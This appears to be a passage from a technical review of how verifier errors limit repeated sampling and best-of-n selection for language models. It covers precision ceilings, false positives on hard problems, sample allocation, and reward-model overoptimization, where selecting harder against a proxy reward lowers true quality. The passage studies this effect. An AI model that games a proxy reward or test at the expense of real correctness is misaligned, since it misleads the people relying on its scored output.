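Proof checkers reliably verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, so errors arise when that statement misrepresents the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks for the proof checker Lean that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Some statements were trivially true, so proving them showed nothing, and others were impossible to prove. In another study they cite, a language model translated answers into formal statements, which a prover then tried to prove. The whole process had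 a precision of 84.5%.

### Errors in the reference labels

The labels also contain errors, which can account for most of the estimate when the FPR is low. The 2,821 programs in the audit described above had passed MBPP's own tests during training but failed the extra tests, so they were all labelled false positives. Fewer than half contained a real bug. Most of the others had failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, supplied inputs that the task didn't allow, expected an unstated convention or ran out of time. The share of programs judged truly wrong fell from 68.8% under the first set of audit rules to 47.6% as the author identified more such faults.

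Stroebl and colleagues had already removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because of a bug in how the extended suite compared very large numbers. They also dropped tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the originals, so the table's 0% rejection rate for correct outputs is partly a result of this choice. Other widely used references have similar problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions contain errors, and in one study 16.4% of the model answers that researchers had treated as wrong were correct.

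Mislabelling distorts the measured FPR more for strong generators. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output and 10% of wrong ones, while the reference marks 3% of correct outputs as wrong. If the generator is right 10% of the time, 1,000 samples contain 900 wrong outputs, and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts the 3 correct outputs that the reference marks as wrong, so the measured FPR is 93/903, or 10.3%. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the verifier accepts 10 of the 100 wrong outputs and all 27 mislabelled ones. The measured FPR is then 37/127, or 29%, although the verifier is the same.

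The outputs that matter most are few. If the verifier accepted three of 300 outputs that the reference marked as wrong, reading those three by hand may settle whether the FPR is 1% or zero. This check can only lower the estimate. To find wrong outputs that the reference marked as correct, the developer also has to read some of the outputs on which the verifier and the reference agree.

### Error rates on hard problems

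Zhou and colleagues found that TPR falls on harder problems, and the fall can be large. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter.

Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, models' ability to verify solutions rose roughly linearly with their ability to solve problems. On easy problems, better solvers were no better at verifying, and on hard ones, verification improved only once the model passed a certain level of ability.

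Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, tested reward models on problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved less than 30% of the time. Bae set each model's threshold so that about 1% of wrong answers passed, a reasonable target given the earlier precision table. The best reward model then accepted 15% of correct answers on MATH-500. The others, on MATH-500 or GPQA, accepted 2% or 3%. When 5% of wrong answers were allowed to pass, the best model accepted 54% of correct answers on MATH-500 but only 3% on GPQA. Filtering would therefore have made the GPQA outputs worse, because a smaller share of correct answers than of wrong ones passed.

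Precision falls further on hard problems because fewer of the model's outputs are correct. Stroebl and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 8B writes a correct program 87% of the time on easier HumanEval tasks and 13% on harder ones. If the verifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 25% on both groups, precision is 0.96 on the easier tasks and 0.37 on the harder ones. Bae advises developers with a learned verifier to estimate its FPR on hard inputs first, and these numbers support that order. A pilot dominated by easy problems would contain few outputs from hard problems, where accepted outputs are most likely to be wrong.

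### What changes with a stronger generator

The effect of generator strength on false positives depends on which rate is measured. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong. They found that this share was higher for weaker models on HumanEval, which limits what such models can gain from resampling. Iyengar used the samples they released but reports the FPR, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found that it rises with generator strength. The FPR was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with accuracy over 17 models was 0.97. Iyengar presents this as a replication, although it measures a different rate.

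Both results can hold because the base rates differ. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 85% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program.

| Per 1,000 programs | Correct | Wrong | FPR | Wrong but accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generator | 100 | 900 | 1.5% | 13.5 | 11.9% |
| Strong generator | 850 | 150 | 31% | 46.5 | 5.2% |

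A wrong program from the strong model is about 21 times as likely to pass as one from the weak model. But the odds that the strong model's programs are correct are 51 times as high, so a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong. If the strong model were right only 60% of the time, however, 17% of its accepted programs would be wrong, a larger share than for the weak model.

The FPR may be rising partly because strong models make subtler mistakes. A weak model's wrong program often fails on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's may fail only on an unusual case that a short test suite omits. Label errors probably contribute too, since they inflate the measured FPR most for accurate generators. Iyengar's MBPP data show the same trend, but they contain 399 tasks, the number before Stroebl and colleagues excluded tasks with faulty references. A researcher could estimate how much of the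 trend is real by hand-checking a sample of the accepted "wrong" programs from each generator.

Verifiers without an answer key show a similar decline. Gupta and Joshi, citing a study by Zhou and colleagues, report that the share of wrong answers such a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generators grew stronger, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. If the verifier accepted 90% of correct answers throughout, its likelihood ratio would drop from 2.8 to less than 1.1, and filtering answers from a generator that is right 80% of the time would raise precision only to 81%. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers instead rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which they attribute to complex problems that only those models can solve. Because both kinds of error can change with the generator, a developer who replaces or retrains it needs a new pilot.

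If the verifier outputs a score, the developer may be able to undo the effect by moving the threshold. Iyengar compared answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on MATH-500 using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, about as many as expected by chance.

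The error rates changed because the larger model's answers scored higher in general, whether they were right or wrong. Suppose correct answers from the small model score around 7 and wrong ones around 4, while the large model's score around 8 and 5. A threshold of 6 is stricter for the small model than for the large one, but raising it to 7 for the large model restores the original TPR and FPR. The reward model separates right from wrong equally well in both cases, so the ROC curve is unchanged. Unit tests return only pass or fail, so there is no threshold to adjust and the remedy is to write better tests. Re-tuning a threshold requires labelled correct answers from the new generator. With only 30 of them, a threshold that appears to accept 90% of correct answers might really accept anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

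## How many samples to draw when the verifier says yes or no

A developer who has measured the base rate, TPR and FPR on a labelled pilot can calculate how often drawing n samples will lead to a correct submission. Extra samples make a correct output more likely, but they also give the verifier more wrong outputs to accept. On a single problem, they never reduce the chance of a correct submission, though that chance soon levels off. Across problems of mixed difficulty, they can do more harm than good if a wrong submission is worse than none.

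### The success formula

Suppose a developer draws up to n samples for one problem and submits the first one that the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects all n, the developer submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Let s be the acceptance rate, and let a = p·TPR be the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted. The k-th sample comes into play only if the verifier has rejected the k − 1 samples before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1). The chance that the k-th sample becomes a correct submission is therefore a·(1 − s)^(k−1). Adding these chances for k = 1 to n gives

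success after n samples = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^n)

The factor in brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one sample, and a/s is the precision from Bayes' rule. As n grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling.

Iyengar proves the same formula for a developer who draws all n samples at once and picks at random among the accepted ones. The proof gives each sample a random arrival time. The first accepted sample to arrive is then a random choice from the accepted ones, so the two procedures succeed equally often. Both versions assume that samples for the same problem are independent, an assumption that near-duplicate outputs would violate.

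For the verifier in the running example (p = 0.2, TPR = 0.9, FPR = 0.1), a is 0.18 and s is 0.26.

| Samples | Coverage | Verifier accepts at least one | Correct submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Ten samples reach 95% of the ceiling. With 16 samples, at least one output is almost always correct, but the developer submits a correct one only 69% of the time.

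A developer who counted every accepted output as correct would report the third column, which is 99% at 16 samples. Scoring math solutions with an answer key can overstate success in a similar way. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores with human readings of full solutions from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models. Solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning remained common regardless of how the models sampled. They distorted pass@n more than the other measures because a single lucky solution among n counts as a success. An answer key therefore also has a precision ceiling if the reasoning must be valid.

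Expected success on a set of problems is the average of the formula over those problems, and difficulty varies a lot. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average MATH problem on 27% of attempts. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The ceiling for the whole set is likewise the average of the per-problem precisions.

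Success can also keep rising for many more samples than in the table. On a problem that the generator never solves, the verifier can accept only false positives, and the first one takes 1/FPR samples on average. Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems in CodeContests, a set of programming-contest tasks. Success on such a set can keep rising slowly over thousands of samples.

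### Small budgets hide false positives

For example, a generator might be right 2% of the time and be checked by either of two verifiers, each with a TPR of 0.9. One verifier accepts no wrong outputs, and the other accepts 1% of them.

| Samples | Success with FPR = 0 | Success with FPR = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 84% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 65% |

A test with four samples per problem could not distinguish these verifiers. Their results can differ only if the second verifier accepts a wrong output, and the chance of that within n samples is at most n·(1 − p)·FPR, or about 4% for n = 4. Iyengar uses this bound to explain why results at small budgets resemble those of a perfect verifier. Dorner and colleagues prove more broadly that accuracy at small budgets generally does not determine accuracy at large ones. It is therefore better to estimate the FPR directly from labelled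 wrong outputs than to extrapolate from success at small budgets.

With an FPR of zero, the ceiling is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p·TPR)^n. This is coverage with the base rate lowered from p to p·TPR, so false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. At p = 0.2, a 95% chance of success requires 14 samples with a TPR of 1, 16 with a TPR of 0.9 and 29 with a TPR of 0.5.

The exception is a verifier that rejects every correct output for a particular problem. Stroebl and colleagues raise this possibility but say it is unclear whether it happens in practice. The string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" would come close to this if the generator never wrote the answer as "1/2".

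### One filtered sample can do worse than one unfiltered

With n = 1, the formula gives p·TPR, which is below p unless the verifier accepts every correct output. Filtering a single sample therefore cannot raise the success rate, because a rejection leaves nothing to submit.

Iyengar measured this loss on SWE-bench Verified, using stored attempts by a software agent and a language model verifier that estimated the probability that each patch was correct. Submitting one patch without a check resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if the estimate was at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%, so the verifier rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

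If a wrong patch does no more harm than a missing one, the developer can submit a rejected patch whenever nothing passes. With one sample, this restores the full 32.5% success rate. The fallback helps less as n grows. In the running example, it raises the success rate with four samples only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

The best threshold also depends on the number of samples. Iyengar's planner chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. With more attempts, the developer can accept losing some correct patches to get higher precision. Averaged over budgets of up to 16 attempts, a fixed threshold of 0.5 was 2.6 percentage points worse than the best choice for each budget, and using no verifier was 3.6 points worse.

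### When a weak generator can never catch up

Repeated sampling is attractive partly because many samples from a cheap model might replace one from an expensive model. If the expensive model's single-sample accuracy exceeds the cheap model's precision after filtering, the precision ceiling prevents the cheap model from matching it with any number of samples.

The weak model can catch up only if the verifier's likelihood ratio is larger than the strong model's odds of being correct divided by the weak model's odds. In the earlier comparison, the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong model 85%, so the ratio of their odds is 51. If all problems are equally hard, a verifier that accepts every correct output therefore needs an FPR below 1.96%. With an FPR of 1.5%, the weak model reaches the strong model's accuracy after 28 samples, but with an FPR of 2.5%, its accuracy can't rise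 above 82% however many samples it draws.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on code, using the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and the extended HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites as the reference. For HumanEval, they had at least 200 programs per task from each model, and 1,000 from Command Light, a weak model that often produced no passing programs. For MBPP, they used at least 50 per task. After excluding tasks with faulty tests, they had 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

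For each model, they compared single-sample accuracy with accuracy among the programs that passed the original tests. The second figure is the ceiling that an unlimited sampling budget would reach. Weaker models had lower ceilings on both benchmarks, and many were below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy. The effect came mostly from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks.

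Some ceilings are uncertain because a model produced no passing program for certain tasks. Stroebl and colleagues bounded these ceilings by setting the precision on those tasks first to 0 and then to 1. Command Light produced no passing program for a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks, even with 1,000 samples per task.

Stroebl and colleagues presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but it first appeared in 2024, and its strongest models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from that year. Others, such as CodeGen and Vicuna, are older. The measured ceilings therefore don't describe current generators or test suites. The condition itself is arithmetic and applies to any pair of models, so a developer can check it with a small pilot sample from each.

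More or better tests raise the ceiling. The comparison above gives the strong model only one unfiltered attempt, and if the strong model can use the same verifier, the weak model has to match a higher figure.

### When a wrong submission is worse than none

So far, a wrong submission has counted the same as no submission. Under that scoring, extra samples cannot reduce success, because the formula rises with n on every problem. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can do more damage than a missing program. Suppose a correct submission scores 1, a wrong one scores −c and an empty one scores 0. Submitting an accepted output then raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 80% for c = 4.

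On a single problem, an accepted answer has the same chance of being correct at every attempt, and that chance is the verifier's precision. If we ignore the compute used for sampling, the best number of attempts is therefore either zero or unlimited. In the running example, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are 9:4, so sampling is worthwhile only if the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is less than 2.25 times the benefit of accepting a correct one.

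The best number of samples is finite when problems differ in difficulty and the developer cannot tell beforehand which ones are hard. Easy problems quickly yield an accepted output, so the problems that remain after several rejections are mostly hard. On hard problems, a larger share of the accepted outputs is wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two difficulty levels, based on Llama 3.1 8B and HumanEval. The solve rates are the ones given earlier, 0.87 on easy tasks and 0.13 on hard ones, and 58% of tasks are easy. As before, the tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. After each attempt, about 10% of the open easy tasks and 65% of the open hard ones still have no accepted program. For 1,000 tasks this gives:

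| Attempt | Tasks still open | Hard tasks among them | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Correct per wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 42% | 559 | 110 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 331 | 83% | 85 | 61 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 184 | 97% | 28 | 39 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 117 | 99.5% | 16 | 25 | 0.62 |

An attempt is worth making if the last column exceeds the cost c. The best number of attempts is therefore three at a cost of 0.7, two at a cost of 1, one at a cost of 2 and none at a cost of 10. At costs below about 0.6, which is the ratio on hard tasks alone, the developer should never stop. (The table multiplies each difficulty's original share of tasks by its chance of surviving the earlier rejections. The paper's printed reward formula uses updated shares at this step, which changes the size of each reward but not its sign, so the optimum is the same.)

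Sampling too long can sharply reduce the average payoff. At a cost of 2, making one attempt per task earns an average of 0.34, while sampling until something passes earns 0.15. At a cost of 1, the gap is smaller, with the best policy earning 0.47 and sampling until something passes earning 0.43.

The same pattern appeared when Stroebl and colleagues replayed real samples. They took 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled their order 1,000 times and each time submitted the first program to pass within the allowed number of attempts. A correct program scored 1, and a wrong one incurred a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a large enough penalty, the best limit was zero. GPT-4o's curves were nearly flat because, for most of the tasks it could solve, it succeeded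 on the first attempt.

The decline was steeper for some models than for others. As the number of attempts grew, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. At low costs, those models could profitably make many more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference, so a limit on attempts tuned on one model may not suit another.

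Newer evidence from mathematics also suggests that late acceptances are less reliable. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, drew up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and checked the final answers with a script. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematicians with doctorates then graded 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from.

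| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that the graders judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the step from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is unlikely to be. Two language models that graded 1,000 solutions per group found fewer errors but the same trend. Many of the errors may be in the reasoning, because the examples Rao and colleagues discuss include correct answers with invalid or missing steps.

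They also prove that the expected share of false positives rises with the number of attempts before the first acceptance. The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects correct outputs and that all solve rates are equally likely at the start. Under these assumptions, the share approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. In the two-difficulty model it levels off at 63%, because even the hard tasks have a solve rate of 13%. Real problem sets often contain some problems that the model almost never solves, so very late acceptances are probably false positives more often than the two-difficulty model implies.

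The right value of c depends on the application. Stroebl and colleagues give no estimate for any real deployment, though they note that a bug in security-sensitive software may become an exploitable vulnerability. The errors in the ten wrong programs they examined by hand varied in severity. One program returned incorrect numbers without any warning, while another only ran too slowly on large inputs. For every model tested, programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were also less readable than correct programs, breaking instructions about naming, comments and line length more often.

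With a labelled pilot, a developer can build the same kind of table for their own problems. They shuffle each problem's samples many times, find the first accepted output in each order, and count how many of these outputs are correct and how many are wrong at each attempt number. This method doesn't assume a particular number of difficulty levels. The rows for later attempts will be noisy because few problems still have no accepted output by then.

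### Planning from a labelled pilot

Within a given budget, a developer can also choose whether to draw a few samples from a large model, many from a small one, or a mixture. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses a pilot to estimate how difficulty and verifier errors vary across problems. It then averages the success formula over that distribution for each option the budget allows and picks the one with the highest predicted success.

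Iyengar calibrated the method on half of a benchmark's tasks, usually with 32 samples per task, and tested its choices on the other half. The test measures regret, the number of percentage points by which a choice falls short of the best option in hindsight. The comparison includes several fixed rules. In one, adapted from work by Singhi and colleagues, the numbers of samples and checks grow as fixed powers of the budget.

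| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, simulated verifier | CodeContests, real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent errors | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| Singhi and colleagues' rule | 11.95 | 0.78 | not tested |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Mix all models equally | 16.73 | 3.62 | 2.33 |
| Use the most accurate model per unit of cost | 19.81 | 5.31 | 3.74 |

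The large losses on MATH overstate the case for planning, because any sensible developer would switch to a cheaper model at the smallest budgets. One sample from the strongest model costs more than the whole budget there, so a developer who always used that model would submit nothing, while SPLIT drew three samples from an 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. On CodeContests with real tests, SPLIT's advantage over always using the strongest model was not statistically significant. When Iyengar changed the prices so that large models cost little more per token than small ones, always using the strongest model beat SPLIT by about half a point.

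SPLIT makes good choices even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, but its regret was about half a point. Most of the error affected every option alike, as happens when the test half contains harder problems, so it did not change the ranking.

The second row of the table shows the effect of ignoring shared weaknesses in planning. A second model helps only to the extent that it solves problems on which the first keeps failing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. Mixing the two would add about 5 points if their failures were independent, but the real gain was 1.6.

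#### Stopping at the first acceptance

If the developer picks at random among accepted outputs, any samples drawn after the first acceptance are wasted. The submission's chance of being correct is already equal to the precision, and more accepted outputs do not change it. In the running example, a developer with a limit of 16 samples who stops at the first acceptance draws only 3.8 on average and succeeds just as often. (Extra accepted outputs do have value if the developer compares them, as AlphaCode did by grouping programs that behaved alike.)

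Stopping early saves less when many problems never yield an accepted output. In Iyengar's simulations of CodeContests, based on measured solve rates and error rates, it cut spending by 5–25% with almost no change in success. Spending the savings on unsolved problems and updating the choice of model after each rejection raised success by an average of 0.56 points over the fixed plan. Most of that gain came from stopping early and reallocating the savings, and the updates added little except at small budgets.

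#### Dividing attempts among problems

A developer with many unsolved problems must also decide which to try next. A further attempt helps most on problems of intermediate difficulty, rather than on the hardest ones. If each attempt solves a problem with probability p, adding one attempt to k planned ones raises the chance of solving it by p·(1 − p)^k, which is greatest at p = 1/(k + 1). A tenth attempt is therefore most useful on problems with a solve rate of 10%. Bae compared published rules that favour hard problems with the best possible allocation when developers fix the number of attempts in advance. The best of these rules achieved at least half of the possible gain on benchmarks that the model mostly solved, but at most 13% on hard ones.

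When a verifier can confirm success, the simplest policy is round-robin, which gives each unsolved problem one attempt before starting the next round. Bae found that other policies clearly beat it only when they had useful information about individual problems, such as a related model's past solve rates. With that information and a perfect verifier, Pythia-1.4B, a small model from 2023, solved 27% of MATH problems, up from 14%, at an average of 16 attempts per problem.

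Bae then added verifier errors. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did not reduce the gain, but accepting wrong answers did.

| FPR | Gain over round-robin for Pythia-1.4B, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1 |
| 1% | 10.1 |
| 2% | 6.7 |
| 5% | 0.6 |

When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the problem leaves the list unsolved. At an FPR of 5%, this happens to most of the hopeless problems, so even round-robin stops attempting them, and a better order would avoid few additional wasted attempts. Pythia-1.4B solved the average problem on only 1.3% of attempts, so about four in five acceptances on a first attempt would be wrong at this FPR. In these conditions, improving the verifier helps more than improving the allocation of attempts. The best order is still from the highest solve rate p to the lowest, because the probability of a correct acceptance is p·TPR whatever the FPR.

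#### Forecasting beyond the pilot

A simpler way to plan is to plot success in the pilot against the number of samples and extend the curve. Iyengar compared SPLIT with one such curve, a power law fitted to the pilot. The figures are average errors in percentage points at sample counts beyond the pilot's, up to 8,192 for MATH and CodeContests but only 16 for individual software agents.

| Forecast | SPLIT | Power law |
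|---|---|---|
| Success, MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Success, SWE-bench Verified, verifier with a threshold | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Success, CodeContests, real tests | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Success, HumanEval, original tests | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Coverage, pool of 175 software-engineering systems | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Success when submitting the top-scoring patch, SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 1.6 |

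The power law did worst where false positives created a ceiling, because it kept predicting growth after success had levelled off. With real tests on code, the two methods differed by less than a point. For coverage, which has no verifier and therefore no precision ceiling, curve fitting was slightly better on MATH and CodeContests, and the methods were statistically tied on the pool of 175 systems. Curve fitting was clearly better for top-score selection, where the result depends on the few highest scores and a small pilot contains few of those.

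## Taking the highest-scoring sample: when best-of-n stalls or reverses

Extra samples can reduce success on a single problem if the verifier outputs a score, but never if it outputs only yes or no. This happens because, as n grows, best-of-n selects samples from higher in the score range, and accuracy falls if the scores there are misleading.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early case of best-of-n reversing in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and had it generate 100 solutions to each training problem, then trained a second model of the same size to predict whether a solution had reached the right answer. Submitting the top-scoring solution out of 100 let the small model slightly outperform a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more solutions, up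 to about 400 per problem, and then began to drop. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide enough search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

### What the ROC curve determines

Let T(F) be the verifier's ROC curve, the TPR at an FPR of F. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a single problem, the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on n, the base rate p and this curve:

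accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)·n·∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)·(1 − F) + p·(1 − T(F))

Here ψ(F) is the probability that a random sample scores below the threshold belonging to F. The subtracted term is the probability of submitting a wrong output. Each of the n samples is wrong with probability 1 − p, which gives the factor n·(1 − p). A wrong sample is selected if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(n−1). The integral averages over how high the wrong sample ranks among wrong outputs. For a perfect verifier, T is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

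With two samples, the accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)·A, where A is the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a random correct output outscores a random wrong one, and it is the usual summary of a scored verifier's quality. Its importance fades as n grows, because ψ(F)^(n−1) shrinks to almost nothing except where F is close to zero. If the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, accuracy approaches

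T′(0)·p / (T′(0)·p + 1 − p)

This is the precision formula again, with the slope of the curve at the origin, T′(0), as the likelihood ratio. The limit depends only on how the verifier behaves at its very highest scores, so how well it separates mediocre outputs from terrible ones makes no difference. If some correct outputs score higher than any wrong output, T(0) is above zero and the limit is 1. For a yes/no verifier with ties broken at random, the slope is TPR/FPR and the limit is the precision ceiling.

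Elsewhere on the curve, the slope at each point is the likelihood ratio for outputs with the corresponding score. If the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, a higher score never lowers the odds of being correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n accuracy cannot fall with n if the curve is concave. So a decline like the one on GSM8K requires that, on at least some problems, a higher score sometimes lowers the odds of being correct. This can happen when the scores of wrong outputs are more spread out than those of correct ones, so that wrong outputs occupy both ends of the range.

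### A reversal worked through

Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time and the scorer is perfect except for one flaw: it gives 1% of wrong answers the top score, above every correct answer. These answers make up 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.7% of all samples. Best-of-n succeeds if none of them is among the n samples and at least one sample is correct, so

accuracy = 0.993^n − 0.693^n

where 0.693 is the probability that a sample is wrong but does not get the top score.

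| Samples | Coverage | Best-of-n accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Accuracy peaks at 11 samples and falls back to 30% by about 170. By 1,000, the developer almost always submits a wrong answer. The area under this scorer's ROC curve is 0.99, which most people would call excellent, but the curve stays at zero until F reaches 0.01 and then jumps to 1. Its slope at the origin is therefore zero, so accuracy approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

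Making the flaw ten times rarer raises the best n only from 11 to 17. Peak accuracy rises to 0.99, and accuracy doesn't fall to 0.50 until about 1,000 samples, instead of 100.

### Why small budgets predict so little

The next table compares three verifiers for a generator that is right 20% of the time. All three have an area of 0.9 under the ROC curve, and ties are broken at random.

| Samples | Accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong outputs | Accepts 80% of correct and no wrong outputs | Ranks 10% of wrong outputs above all correct ones, the rest below |
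|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

A test with two samples per problem could not distinguish these verifiers, because accuracy at n = 2 depends only on the area. At n = 4, accuracy still differs by only a few points.

Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any verifier whose best-of-n accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of samples, there are other verifiers that give almost the same accuracy up to that number but eventually fall to zero or climb to 100%. Knowing that the accuracy curve is concave rules out the fall to zero, but accuracy could still climb to 100%, so small-n results give no useful upper limit on it.

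The effect appeared in the experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models. The verifier was a language model that scored each answer from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the scores were averaged. On one GSM8K question, best-of-n accuracy was nearly identical for different verifiers up to three samples and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at small budgets but differed clearly at larger ones.

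### Drawing until a score clears a threshold

An alternative to best-of-n is rejection sampling, which draws outputs until one scores above a threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. In the running example, best-of-4 is right 49% of the time, compared with 69% for rejection sampling at an average of 3.8 draws. Rejection sampling stops as soon as an output passes, which leaves more draws for unlucky runs, whereas best-of-n always makes n draws. The advantage disappears at large budgets, where both methods approach the same limit.

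With rejection sampling, the threshold controls the budget only indirectly, and drawing outputs one after another is slower than drawing them in parallel.

To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues drew 1,000 responses to each of a few questions, estimated the ROC curves and compared the predicted accuracies with simulated ones. For one GSM8K question answered by Llama-3.2-3B, the predictions were within one percentage point of the simulated accuracies. The curves and the simulations used the same 1,000 responses, so the agreement confirms the formulas but doesn't show how well a small pilot would forecast new results. Rejection sampling stayed ahead of best-of-n on that question even though one verifier's curve was partly non-concave. Across all of GSM8K and MATH-500, with at most 25 draws per question, rejection sampling led at small budgets and best-of-n caught up at larger ones.

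The theorem does not cover the scorer with the 1% flaw, because its curve is not concave, but a threshold can help even more there. A threshold low enough to admit every correct answer also admits the 1% of wrong answers, so precision is 0.3/0.307, or 98%, after an average of 3.3 draws, while best-of-n never exceeds 91%. But if the threshold is so high that only the top score passes, every accepted answer is wrong.

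### Graded quality and reward models

Reward models usually score qualities that come in degrees, such as helpfulness. Measuring a decline in true quality then takes a great many human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, used the proxies for best-of-n, and recorded the score that the large "gold" model gave to each winner. The gold score rose and then fell, following the formula

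gold score = d·(α − β·d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far best-of-n shifts the output distribution from the generator's own. α sets the initial gain and β the strength of the decline. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The decline is gradual because d grows so slowly with n. If the score peaks at 50 samples, it does not return to its starting level until about 340,000 samples. This decline, called overoptimization, can therefore be much milder than in the 1% example.

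Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, who say such extrapolation is impossible, because their theorem concerns arbitrary verifiers. A pattern that holds within one family of reward models may not hold for the next verifier. The fit also used gold scores at up to 1,000 samples per prompt, far more than a typical pilot contains.

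Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger generator gained less from best-of-n, but its gold score peaked at almost the same n.

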